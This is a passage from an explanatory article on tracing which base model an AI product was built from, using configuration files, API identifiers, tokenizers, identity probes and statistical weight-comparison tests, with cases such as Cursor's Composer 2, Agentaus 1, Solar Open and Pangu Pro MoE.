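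The presence of a copyright notice is stronger evidence than its absence, because a developer can delete a notice in seconds but has little to gain by crediting a rival for work the rival didn't do. But a notice may cover only part of a product, such as some code or a tokenizer. Upstage, one of the Korean contestants, left Zhipu's copyright notices in its code and still advanced, because copied code doesn't show that anyone copied weights.

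Older documents can help an analyst interpret new ones. NVIDIA's *rakutenai-7b-instruct* reproduces the description of an earlier Rakuten model, which openly names Mistral-7B as its base. When Rakuten (2025) announced version 3.0 in December, it credited "the best models from the open source community", but by March the word "models" had been removed. The edit may only have been stylistic, and I would not accuse a company over one deleted word, but it would be a good reason to check the configuration file.

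Sometimes an openly published name reveals a model's origin. Zimubang discusses Alpie, a model by the Indian company 169PI that the local press called India's DeepSeek. Alpie's documentation led to the name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which shows that the weights started as Alibaba's Qwen and that DeepSeek R1 was the teacher. The article jokes that Alpie simply is DeepSeek R1, and an analyst who read only the first word of the name would have made that mistake about the base model.

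### Names in a service's replies

When a company offers a model only as a service, outsiders have no configuration file to read, but they can inspect the service's replies. Programs send requests through an interface called an API, and the reply usually contains other data besides the text, such as the number of tokens used and an identifier for the model.

Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning a base model. Zimubang reports that developers found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in the API's replies. The "kimi-k2p5" part matches Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning, and "0317" looks like 17 March.

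Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Willison (2026) reproduces a statement of 20 March in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and explained that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor had not mentioned this arrangement when it launched Composer 2.

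The confirmation settled which base model Cursor had used but left some doubt about how much Cursor had added. According to eWeek, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of the pretraining rather than of all the computing. If eWeek's version is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing on the model as Moonshot had, which is nine times the European Commission's one-third threshold. Cursor would then count as the provider in Europe, while Cisco's definition would still link Composer 2 to Kimi. Its successor, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

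An identifier alone is weaker evidence than this case suggests, because the operator can put any text in that field. The identifier may be left over from testing, or the service may send some requests to a different model when the usual one is busy. Cursor's identifier was more convincing than most because it contained so much mundane internal detail that nobody would bother to invent. A developer can remove such a name with one edit once people start talking about it, so an analyst should save the complete reply, with the time and the request that produced it, before telling anyone.

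### The tokenizer

An analyst who has two models' tokenizer files can compare their vocabularies. If tens of thousands of tokens have the same ID numbers in both, somebody copied the tokenizer. The vocabulary also gives hints about the mixture of training data, but a search for the base model depends mainly on whether two vocabularies match.

An outside analyst can make a rougher comparison using token counts, because services charge by the token and usually report how many they used. Suppose a service reports 12 tokens for a message containing only the letter "a", and 34 for a message containing only a very long Finnish word. The letter takes one token, so the other 11 come from the wrapping the service adds to every message, which leaves 23 for the Finnish word. The analyst then runs the same word through public tokenizers. If one splits it into 23 tokens and the rest into 19 or 27, that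 one becomes a candidate.

A single matching token count could be luck, particularly in plain English, which many tokenizers split almost identically. Tokenizers differ more on Tamil, long numbers and oddly indented code, so matches there are stronger evidence. A service can prevent this comparison by rounding its token counts or withholding them.

A derived model usually keeps its base's tokenizer, because each token's number points to a particular row of weights. If a developer swaps the tokenizer, those rows no longer match the right pieces of text, and the model needs further training to recover. A different tokenizer doesn't rule out a borrowed base, though. Rakuten's engineers kept Mistral's weights for their earlier model but extended its vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 48,000 so that Japanese would take fewer tokens. A matching tokenizer also isn't proof of a borrowed base, as StableLM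 and Pythia show.

### Questions about identity, dates and politics

A model that is asked who made it cannot look up a record of its training. It produces a likely answer based on its training examples and any instructions the operator has added to the conversation without showing the user.

| Clue | What else could produce it | What it takes to change |
|---|---|---|
| The name the model gives | Hidden instructions; training text containing another chatbot's conversations | One line of instructions, or some fine-tuning |
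| Stated knowledge cutoff | Another developer who stopped collecting text in the same month; a teacher's copied answer | One line of instructions |
| Political refusals | Rules that bind every developer in a country; a teacher's answers; a separate filter on the service | Fine-tuning, or removing the filter |
| Style of reasoning | The same teacher, or a published training method | Retraining on different examples, or hiding the reasoning |

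Developers put work into a model's answers about its identity, which are part of the product. The prompts that rakuten-junliu used to calibrate the compressed Rakuten model included questions about identity, and the sample query on the download page is "Who are you?" in Japanese.

The answers can also lead a reader to confuse the teacher model with the base model. Marlin may have picked up the American chatbot's manner, and perhaps its name, during fine-tuning. Somebody who only chatted with Marlin might conclude it was American, even though its configuration and tokenizer pointed to Seoul.

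A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. An analyst can estimate it by asking the model about events month by month and noting where the correct answers stop. This is harder to fake than a date the model states, but the estimate is imprecise because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, and the model sees little text about the final months. Even a precise date rules out few developers, since several laboratories may have stopped collecting text at about the same time.

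A model's refusals are stronger evidence of its origin when they are unexpected. Chinese developers have legal reasons to make their models avoid certain subjects, so these refusals do little to distinguish one Chinese laboratory from another. An Australian company selling to Australia's defence department has no such reason, so if its model avoids the same subjects, the behaviour probably originated outside the company.

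### Agentaus 1

Trellis Data, a company in Canberra, released a model called Agentaus 1 in November 2026. A Chinese base model would embarrass Trellis more than most companies. Information Age's *'Sovereign' Australian AI uses part of China's DeepSeek model* (2026) reports that Trellis advertised Agentaus 1 as "sovereign" and "defence grade" and holds contracts with the Department of Defence and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission. When the federal government banned DeepSeek from its devices in 2025, Trellis's chief executive responded by calling on the government to adopt more home-grown AI (AAP, *Trellis Data Urges Australian Government to Invest in Sovereign AI*).

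The launch claims gave outsiders little to check. Telecompaper's *Trellis Data launches 220-billion-parameter sovereign AI model in Australia* notes that the company claimed to rank 43rd globally among foundation models but didn't identify the benchmark. On the day of the launch, the Chinese technology site Kuaikeji (2026) reported in *中国一开源，全球都自研* that users had tested the service three times with a public fingerprinting website, which matched it to DeepSeek V4 Flash-0731 each time. Repeating the test makes a random error less likely, but a flaw in the tool would produce the same wrong answer every time. Kuaikeji also found it suspicious that the service was unavailable in China, but a defence supplier could have ordinary reasons for that.

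The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, ran a more careful test. Its analysts switched off the model's reasoning mode, set the randomness to zero and blocked web searches, whose results would enter the model's input and change its answers. At zero randomness, a model always picks the most probable next token, so it gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same question. Two independently trained models might start an answer the same way, but their answers usually diverge after the first different word, so long identical passages are unlikely to arise by chance.

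ASPI found that Agentaus 1 refused to answer some questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China and answered others incorrectly. Asked about reports of internment camps in Xinjiang, it replied that such camps "do not exist" but vocational training centres do. It declined to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and offered to talk about China's economic development instead. After ASPI made further attempts, it described the massacre accurately, so the information was already in the model. Some of its answers matched DeepSeek's exactly or almost exactly, and ASPI's Max Balafoutis argued this was unlikely to be a coincidence.

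Balafoutis also reported that the model did not repeat DeepSeek's wording when ASPI used the official web application. Users of the application can't turn off web search or randomness, and either could prevent a match, so this result is only weak evidence against the others. It does mean that an ordinary customer could use Agentaus 1 for months without seeing a DeepSeek sentence.

Trellis did not answer Information Age's question about whether DeepSeek was the foundation model. It said one of its models reused DeepSeek's tokenizer, which is available under the MIT licence, and that this was standard practice. It added that the tokenizer "carries no weights, no knowledge, no opinions, and no intelligence", and said the model it supplies to national security clients had never used it. Trellis acknowledges the DeepSeek tokenizer in the model card for Agentaus 1, which it released in late November.

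Trellis is right about tokenizers in general, but a tokenizer doesn't determine what a model says about Xinjiang. The company didn't offer another explanation for the matching answers.

ASPI's argument also has a weakness. Balafoutis called the tokenizer "strong, though not quite conclusive" evidence that Trellis had built Agentaus 1 on DeepSeek because, as Information Age relays it, removing a tokenizer from a foundation model without taking other information along can be very difficult. This seems backwards. Anyone can copy a tokenizer by itself, since it is a separate file, but replacing a model's tokenizer while keeping its weights is difficult. I would call the match moderate evidence, because we would expect it if Trellis had started from DeepSeek's weights, but also if the company's account were true.

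The matching sentences are more informative, and they have at least three possible sources. Trellis may have fine-tuned DeepSeek's weights, or it may have trained other weights on DeepSeek's answers. Or both models may have learned stock phrases from the same Chinese official texts, which is more plausible for a phrase like "vocational training centres" than for a whole answer. Identical answers to everyday questions, about bread or bicycle repair, would make shared official texts a very unlikely explanation.

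On this evidence, Agentaus 1 probably took more from DeepSeek than the tokenizer, and the simplest explanation is that it was built on a DeepSeek base model. Trellis, which told Information Age that it welcomes scrutiny, could settle this by letting an independent laboratory compare the model's weights with DeepSeek's. The laboratory would have to examine the national security model separately, because ASPI's results cover only Agentaus 1.

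### Hunter Alpha and Ox Alpha

OpenRouter lets developers query many companies' models through one interface. These companies sometimes use it for stealth releases, which bring them feedback from people who don't know whose model they are using. In February 2026 a model called Pony Alpha appeared there, and five days later the Chinese company Zhipu confirmed that the model was part of its GLM-5 system.

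Hunter Alpha followed on 11 March. *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (Baptista, 2026) described why many developers thought it was DeepSeek's unreleased V4. Its profile page listed one trillion weights and room for a million tokens of input, both close to what the Chinese press expected of V4. Its answers described it as Chinese and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same month as DeepSeek's own chatbot, but the model refused to name its developer. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought its reasoning style was probably the strongest signal because it "is hard to disguise".

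Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, disagreed. He thought Hunter Alpha was probably not DeepSeek V4, because it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing models and had different architectural patterns. On 18 March, Xiaomi announced that Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its MiMo-V2-Pro, according to The Standard.

Much of the case for DeepSeek rested on rumours about V4. Nobody outside the company had a copy, so the matching size and input length showed only that Hunter Alpha resembled what journalists had predicted. Ozkul had better evidence, because he compared Hunter Alpha with DeepSeek's existing models and found a difference. His inference could still have been wrong, since DeepSeek might have changed its tokenizer for V4, and one correct answer doesn't prove that a method is reliable.

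By August some analysts had better tools. The coding model Ox Alpha appeared on 20 August, free to use and with a context window of 1,048,576 tokens. *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (Riley, 2026) describes how a developer known as unclecode tested it with modelprint, a program that sends nine probes to a service and compares the responses with those of known models. Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3, by Z.ai (the new name of Zhipu), on six of the nine. Four of the six matches were on token counts, adjusted to make services comparable. No other laboratory's best candidate matched more than two of those four.

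This is good evidence about the tokenizer but weak evidence about everything else, since only two of the other five probes matched. Unclecode said that matching results prove shared infrastructure but not identity. Some circumstantial evidence pointed to Z.ai, which had used OpenRouter for Pony Alpha and had released GLM-5.3 six days before Ox Alpha appeared.

Other people studied the tokenizer and came to different conclusions. One analysis suggested it was OpenAI's cl100k_base vocabulary, which Riley thought odd for a Chinese model. *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) reported an analysis that pointed to Microsoft's MAI models. Some testers suggested Xiaomi, perhaps because of what had happened in March. Constantin cites the analyst Andrew Curran, who observed that everyone had become less certain overnight. As of 23 August, no company had said it built Ox Alpha.

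The tokenizer readings may conflict less than they seem. OpenAI published cl100k_base, so a Chinese developer could have started from it and added Chinese tokens. The token counts would then be close to OpenAI's for English text but not for Chinese. An analyst who tested mostly English strings might attribute the model to an American company, while one who tested a wider range attributed it to Z.ai. Token counts identify a vocabulary, but identifying the company also requires knowing everyone who uses that vocabulary.

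Programmers using the model were sending their employers' code to a company that might be under US restrictions, and they had no reliable way to check. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, in January 2025. Riley also found that OpenRouter's page listed the provider as keeping users' prompts, while another service offering the same model promised to keep nothing.

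### Why models from different developers look alike

Dewhurst may have been right that reasoning style reflects how a developer trained a model, but two developers can train their models in much the same way. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's MiMo team, used to work at DeepSeek and mentions having seen DeepSeek R1 being built. Researchers who change employers bring their opinions about which examples to collect, how to score an attempt and how long a model should think before answering. This is an obvious possible explanation for why Hunter Alpha reasoned like a DeepSeek model, and it doesn't require copied weights, but The Standard's report doesn't establish it.

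Shared data has a similar effect. Developers collect text from the same public web, often from the same prepared datasets, and many add answers from the same few leading models. Two models trained on the same model's answers can sound alike even if their developers have had no contact. A familiar phrase in K2-Horizon's output could have come from any of the four companies' models that contributed to its data, or from the web pages that all of them trained on.

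DeepSeek published the structure of V3, and other developers borrowed from it because it worked. Free software for running models also encourages developers to keep to familiar formats, because they can then use existing programs, as Arcee did with its parsers. Customer demand makes models more alike too. People who run AI agents want models that accept very long inputs, and both Hunter Alpha and Ox Alpha accepted about a million tokens. By August, an input limit of that size was hardly any help in identifying who had built a model.

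For this reason, an analyst shouldn't treat each resemblance as independent evidence. One would expect any well-funded Chinese laboratory in early 2026 to build a model with Hunter Alpha's size, capacity for long input and emphasis on reasoning. Given one of these features, the others were not very surprising, and together they pointed to a group of companies far more than to DeepSeek. None of the developers Baptista quoted mentioned Xiaomi. This is an example of the open-set problem, in which the true source may not be among the candidates compared.

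Before running a test, it helps to ask which candidates would give different results. If DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai are all expected to offer a million tokens of input, checking the input length can't distinguish them. Testing the tokenizer might, if the analyst uses strings that the three are known to split differently. A copied configuration can identify the base model, as it did for Rakuten. For a stealth release with no files to read, the simple checks can usually only help the analyst choose which models to test next.

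## Comparing the weights of two models

A developer who copies a model can rename the entries in its configuration file and change its answers about who made it, but the model still has to run on the copied weights. An analyst who has the weight files of both a suspect model and a possible base model can compare them directly. This comparison gives the strongest technical evidence about a model's base. Some comparisons take less than a minute, but interpreting the result takes more care. In January 2026 the head of a Korean start-up accused a rival of copying because some of the weights in two models had a similarity of 0.99 out of 1, but unrelated models turned out to score just as high.

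### Why copied weights are recognisable

If two laboratories train the same design on the same text but start from different random weights, they end up with unrelated weights. A large network has a vast number of possible sets of weights that work about equally well, and training adjusts the weights little by little from their starting values, so each run ends with a different set.

Parts of a network are also interchangeable. Each layer of a transformer contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations that respond to patterns in the input. If unit 12 responds to French in one model, unit 9,000 might do so in the other, because nothing in the design or the data favours either position.

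Analysts often measure the agreement between two models' weights by cosine similarity. This treats two lists of numbers as arrows, and equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For two unrelated lists of n random numbers centred on zero, it is typically within about 1/√n of zero. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has nearly 17 million entries, so the cosine similarity of two unrelated matrices of that size would typically be within about 0.0002 of zero.

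Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work, so developers adjust them only slightly, usually in much less time than pretraining took. *HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that the direction of a model's weights stays stable during later training. In slides on the method, Zeng, Wang and colleagues show that models fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA keep a high cosine similarity to it, while models trained separately score almost zero. They also tried to remove the resemblance by penalising a model during training for similarity to LLaMA's weight direction. The model's performance quickly deteriorated, so a thief cannot easily remove the resemblance through further training.

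### The permutation test

To interpret a similarity score, an analyst needs to know what unrelated models would score. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford get this baseline by shuffling one of the two models.

The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested for refutation, is that the two models started from independently drawn random weights. It concerns only the starting weights, so it can be true even if the models were trained on identical data and one learned from the other's answers.

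The analyst then chooses a score for how similar the two models are. One simple score is the negative of the distance between corresponding weights, summed over the layers, so that closer models score higher.

The analyst then shuffles the hidden units. Each unit has incoming and outgoing weights, and if the analyst moves all of them with the unit to its new position, the model gives exactly the same answers as before. The usual methods for choosing starting weights and the usual training algorithms treat all positions alike, so the same training could just as easily have produced the shuffled model.

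The analyst makes many shuffled copies of the first model and scores each against the second. If the models are unrelated, the first model's real order has no special connection to the second, and its score could rank anywhere among the shuffled ones. If one descends from the other, their units still occupy the same positions, and the real order should beat every shuffle. The p-value expresses this ranking:

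p = (1 + number of shuffles scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 2 with two versions of a chatbot called Vicuna, using 99 shuffled copies of Llama 2 each time. Vicuna 1.1 descends from the first LLaMA, and 62 of the shuffled copies resembled it at least as closely as the real Llama 2 did, giving a p-value of 0.63. Vicuna 1.5 descends from Llama 2, and no shuffled copy resembled it as closely as the real Llama 2 did, so the p-value was 1/100.

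A p-value of 0.01 means that about one unrelated pair in a hundred would rank this high, not that the models have a 1% chance of being unrelated. An analyst who compared a suspect model with 200 unrelated models would expect about two such results by chance.

Reaching one in a million this way would take about a million shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a shortcut. They pair each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using every unit once, and check whether the paired units have similar position numbers. For unrelated models, the pairing amounts to a random reordering, so a known formula can replace the shuffles by giving the probability that the position numbers would match this closely by chance. The test then combines the results from all the layers.

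They tried these tests on 21 models that share the design of the 7-billion-weight Llama. These make 210 pairs, of which 69 are related and 141 are not. The tests identified every related pair. Some of the results for Llama 2 were:

| Compared with Llama 2 | Related? | p-value from 99 shuffles | p-value from paired units |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (first version) | No | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | No | 0.63 | 0.16 |
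| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The last three values are so small that ordinary computer arithmetic can barely represent them. The result for Llemma, a mathematics model, is the most impressive of the three because its further training used about 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2's pretraining. Comparing the models' next-token predictions worked much worse. By that measure, Code Llama differed more from its base, Llama 2, than the unrelated Amber did.

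To check whether shared training data causes false alarms, the team trained two models with the same 7-billion-weight design on the same dataset, changing only the starting weights and the order of the text. At four points in training, the p-values from paired units were between 0.64 and 0.82, as expected for unrelated models. The runs stopped at 18 billion tokens, which is early by current standards. The unrelated Llama-type models were fully trained and also caused no false alarms, but they had learned from different data.

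If a company suspects that another model was copied from its own, the p-value relies on assumptions about how the company trained its model but none about how the suspect was trained. It therefore remains valid even if the suspect's developer lies about the training. The test may still miss a copy.

### Disguised weights and altered designs

A thief who knows about the test can fine-tune a model and then shuffle its hidden units. The model works as well as before, but its units no longer line up with the original's, so the test can't be used to detect the copying.

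Zhu and colleagues therefore built a variant that doesn't depend on the units' positions. In most current models, each hidden unit multiplies two intermediate results, called the gate and the up-projection. The analyst runs the same text through both models and records both results for every unit. They then pair units in one model with units in the other, first using only the gate values and then using only the up-projection values, and check whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling moves a unit's gate and up-projection together, so if unit 12 has become unit 9,000, both pairings should match those two units. If the models are unrelated, the pairings should agree only by chance.

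The test also works when the models have different numbers of units or layers. Older designs such as GPT-2 lack the gate, so the analyst first trains a small gated network to imitate one of the model's layers and then tests the imitation. A fine-tuned version of GPT-2 matched its base with a score of about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹, while GPT-2 and its separately trained predecessor scored 0.36.

The variant detected a copy despite a fairly determined attempt to hide it. The team took Vicuna 1.5 and retrained the hidden units of each of its 32 layers from scratch, one layer at a time, with twice as many units as before. Every retrained layer still matched Llama 2. The test can also locate borrowed parts. Meta made its 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 by pruning the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, and the test identified which of the larger model's layers Meta had kept. An inspector in the Korean contest would need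 this kind of detail, because one borrowed component was enough to disqualify an entrant.

This flexibility removes the test's mathematical guarantee, but its scores on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread out as p-values should be. For the two models trained on the same data, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.44, 0.34 and finally 0.03 as training went on. One score that low is not surprising among the experiment's sixteen, but a longer run would show whether shared data slowly lowers the score.

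HuRef, the earlier method, handles disguises by algebra. A transformer's attention mechanism uses two matrices, W_Q and W_K, and the result depends only on the product of W_Q with W_K turned on its side (W_Kᵀ). A thief can multiply the first by any invertible matrix C and the second by its inverse. Both matrices then look different, but the product doesn't change:

(W_Q C)(C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ) = W_Q W_Kᵀ

HuRef compares products of this kind. It can also turn them into a picture of a dog, which a company can publish as its model's fingerprint without revealing the weights. Related models get similar dogs. Zeng and colleagues report that 94.74% of the answers were correct in a test with 72 people. The company adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that it made the picture honestly. A supplier like Trellis could in principle use such a scheme to answer questions about its base model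 while keeping its weights private. But Zhu and colleagues found other disguises that defeat HuRef.

In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare the internal values that two models produce from the same sentences. They find which sentences produce similar values within each model, then use centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how well the two patterns agree. CKA is unaffected by the order of the units and works for models of different widths. Using 200 samples from a question-and-answer dataset, they found an average similarity of 0.96 between Llama 2 and its derivatives, and 0.24 between Llama 2 and unrelated models.

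REEF did much worse in a later comparison in *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *AWM* used 90 pairs of unrelated models and 60 pairs of a base model and its derivative, including derivatives that developers had pruned, extended to images or trained much further. REEF gave the unrelated pairs average scores above 40 out of 100, and some exceeded 95. One possible reason is that models trained on similar text come to treat similar sentences alike, even if they share no weights.

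The AWM method first examines the word embeddings, the table that gives each token its starting list of numbers. It compares the rows for tokens in both models' vocabularies to detect whether somebody has reordered the columns or flipped their signs. It then undoes those changes in the attention matrices and compares the matrices with a version of CKA, which also ignores rotations. The whole comparison takes less than 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

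| Method | Derivatives caught when 1% of unrelated pairs raise a false alarm | Average score of unrelated pairs, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 100% | 0.5 (7B models), 0.3 (13B models) |
| HuRef | 87% | 3.6 (7B), 2.2 (13B) |
| REEF | 30% | 42 (7B), 47 (13B) |

AWM gave no unrelated pair a score above 1.5, while the ordinary fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 scored between 96 and 100. It also identified Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder after 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, which HuRef failed to do. Its weakest match, a one-billion-weight Llama pruned from a much larger model, still scored 12 standard deviations from the average unrelated pair.

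The team tested its own method on pairs it chose, and the first author also led the work on HuRef, one of the methods that the new one outperformed. The method raised no false alarms on the 90 unrelated pairs, but those pairs come from only 20 models, so they are not 90 independent trials. Even 90 independent trials without a false alarm would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. The wide gap between the scores of related and unrelated pairs is more persuasive than the absence of errors.

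The same results show that an analyst needs to know the baseline before calling a low score a failure. In the REEF study, HuRef gave Llemma a similarity to Llama 2 of only 0.23, which Zhang and colleagues considered a sharp loss of performance. But unrelated models average less than 0.04 on HuRef, and the AWM study put Llemma eight standard deviations away from them. The opposite mistake, treating a high score as proof without a baseline, caused the dispute over Solar Open.

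### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

On 1 January 2026 Seok-hyun Ko, the head of the start-up Sionic AI, alleged on the code-sharing site GitHub that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage was one of five finalists in the Korean contest, and its entry would have ended if the accusation had been accurate. The government was due to eliminate one finalist that month, according to Digital Today.

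Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the normalisation weights of Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air. Transformers repeatedly rescale the numbers passing through them to keep training stable, and these weights set the scale for each position, of which both models have 4,096. Most weights in a model start as random numbers centred on zero, so their cosine similarity between unrelated models is near zero. But normalisation weights usually start at 1 and remain mostly positive, so their cosine similarity is high between any two models.

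Sionic AI then rechecked its own claim. For two lists a and b, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The mean-centred version, known as the Pearson correlation, first subtracts each list's average, written ā or b̄:

r(a, b) = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / (√Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × √Σ (bᵢ − b̄)²)

The list a = (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) rises steadily, while b = (1.1, 0.8, 1.1) dips in the middle. Their cosine is 3.00 / √(3.02 × 3.06), or about 0.987, which looks like a near-perfect match. Both lists average 1.0, and subtracting that leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.2, 0.1). The products of the corresponding numbers are −0.01, 0 and 0.01, which add up to zero, so the correlation is exactly 0. The cosine was high only because all six numbers are close to 1.

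The same thing happens in longer lists. If the numbers in each list typically differ from that list's average by a fraction c of the average, and the variations in the two lists are unrelated, the cosine is about 1/(1 + c²). Variation of 10% gives a cosine of 0.99, and variation of 23% gives 0.95.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* compares Solar Open with GLM-4.5-Air. It also includes INTELLECT-3, a known derivative that its developer fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and a Microsoft Phi model as an unrelated control.

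| Pair | Cosine | Mean-centred correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 on average, 0.99 in the closest layer | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The original measure gave as much reason to suspect copying from Microsoft's model as from Zhipu's. If Upstage had copied GLM, layer 10 of Solar Open should resemble layer 10 of GLM much more than layer 30, but the cosine similarity averaged 0.950 for layers with the same number and 0.940 for all other combinations. Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the numbers, so it doesn't reflect the difference between GLM's normalisation weights, which average about 1.0, and Solar Open's, which average about 0.3 to 0.4.

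Fine-tuning changed these weights in INTELLECT-3, but far too little to hide their origin in GLM. Sionic AI found that it had changed more than 90% of them in the first three layers, but fewer than 10% after the first dozen or so. The average change was about 0.0005 in the first layer and 0.000001 in a late one.

The recheck removed the evidence for copying but did not prove that Upstage had trained its model from scratch. Sionic AI itself concluded that normalisation weights are not enough to determine whether the model was copied, since the ones it compared make up less than 0.0002% of the model. Someone who had copied a model could also easily disguise these weights. They could multiply each one into the matrix that follows it and then set it to 1, which would not change the model's answers. They could also reorder the 4,096 positions throughout the model, which would reduce the correlation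 to nearly zero. Comparing the main weight matrices, using a test designed to withstand reordering, would give much stronger evidence for or against copying.

### Logs and checkpoints as a defence

Upstage responded within a day. On 2 January its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, held a public briefing. According to Digital Today, he showed training logs and checkpoints, called the similarity a statistical illusion and demanded an apology. A machine learning researcher at Kakao, another Korean technology company, also publicly rejected the claim.

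Kim was right about cosine similarity, but some of his other arguments were weaker. He pointed out that the disputed weights made up about 0.0004% of Solar Open and said that the rest was completely different from other models. The small share shows how little evidence Ko had, but not that the rest is different. Kim also noted that Solar Open's tokenizer shares only 80,000 of its 196,000 entries with the other model's. That is 41% of Solar Open's entries and 53% of the other tokenizer's 150,000, but neither figure is much evidence about the weights.

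The logs and checkpoints were better evidence. A training log records the model's error as training proceeds, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved along the way. When a model starts from random weights, its first predictions are no better than guesses. With 196,000 tokens to choose from, its error on the usual scale starts near the natural logarithm of 196,000, about 12.2, and then falls over a long period. The error of a model built on GLM's weights would normally start much lower, or fall very quickly if the developer had replaced the tokenizer.

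A log is only a file of numbers, so a dishonest developer could invent one. Checkpoints would be harder to fake, because the earliest should look random, each should lie close to the one before, and the last should lead to the released model. An auditor could run a permutation test between an early checkpoint and GLM, then resume training from one checkpoint and check whether the weights end up close to the next one. This would require access to the files and the training data, and some rented chips, so it can't be done by an audience at a briefing.

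The defence also depends on the developer having kept the records and being willing to show them. The records reveal a good deal about its methods, so a company might refuse for ordinary commercial reasons, and a refusal would be weak evidence of copying. Upstage had a strong incentive to release its records, and its final weights were public, so outsiders could compare them with GLM's without its help. Once Ko's measure had been discredited and Upstage had shown its logs, there was little evidence left that it had copied GLM's weights.

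### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

An earlier accusation also rested on a statistic that unrelated models can share. In July 2025, Yoon, Chun and colleagues, publishing as the Honest AGI Community, claimed in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. They alleged that Huawei had used upcycling, which copies parts of an ordinary model to create the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and had then trained the result further. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building Pangu by further training another company's model.

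The accusers calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's attention matrices, which measures how widely the weights are spread. They found that the resulting profile across a model's layers stays distinctive even after extensive further training, and that Pangu's profile resembled Qwen's.

The method's weakness is that it reduces each matrix, with its millions of weights, to a single number. Two developers who use similar starting values, training settings and designs might get similar profiles without sharing any weights. In the AWM study's comparison, the method caught 75% of derivatives at a 1% false-positive rate. On average, the derivatives were only 1.4 standard deviations from the unrelated pairs, compared with about 300 for AWM. Many unrelated pairs must therefore score nearly as high as real derivatives.

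Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, also found that standard deviation profiles could not clearly separate independently trained models from pairs in the same series, meaning models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. Their alternative, Trace, takes the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each matrix and compares how this changes from layer to layer. For weights that average about zero, that is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, so Trace closely resembles the accusers' measure but covers more of the model's matrices. Chen and colleagues report that models from the same series score higher on Trace than unrelated ones. This supports the suspicion that such profiles partly reflect how a developer trains its models, as well as which weights it started from.

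The resemblance between Pangu and Qwen is therefore some evidence of copying, but not enough to establish it given Huawei's denial. Because Huawei had released the model, a better test, AWM, was possible in principle. AWM recognised all ten of the upcycled models in its trial, including Mixtral, which Mistral made from its own 7-billion-weight model. A similar training method could explain why Pangu and Qwen have similar profiles, but a position-by-position match between their attention matrices would be very hard to explain that way.

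### What a match leaves open

In January 2024 somebody leaked a 70-billion-weight model called Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, acknowledged that it was one of his company's earlier models. Zhu and colleagues later compared Miqu's weights with those of Meta's Llama 2 70B and got a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. When they compared Miqu with Llama 3.1 70B, which has a similar design but separately trained weights, the p-value was 0.57.

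That result is about the strongest statistical evidence possible that Miqu and Llama 2 share weights, but it is no evidence that Mistral was involved. Anyone who downloaded Llama 2 could have done the further training, and the p-value would have been just as small. An analyst who had only the weights might have attributed Miqu to Meta. A weight comparison also couldn't settle whether HUMAIN or MiniMax did the Arabic training of HUMAIN M3, because the final weights would match MiniMax M3 either way.

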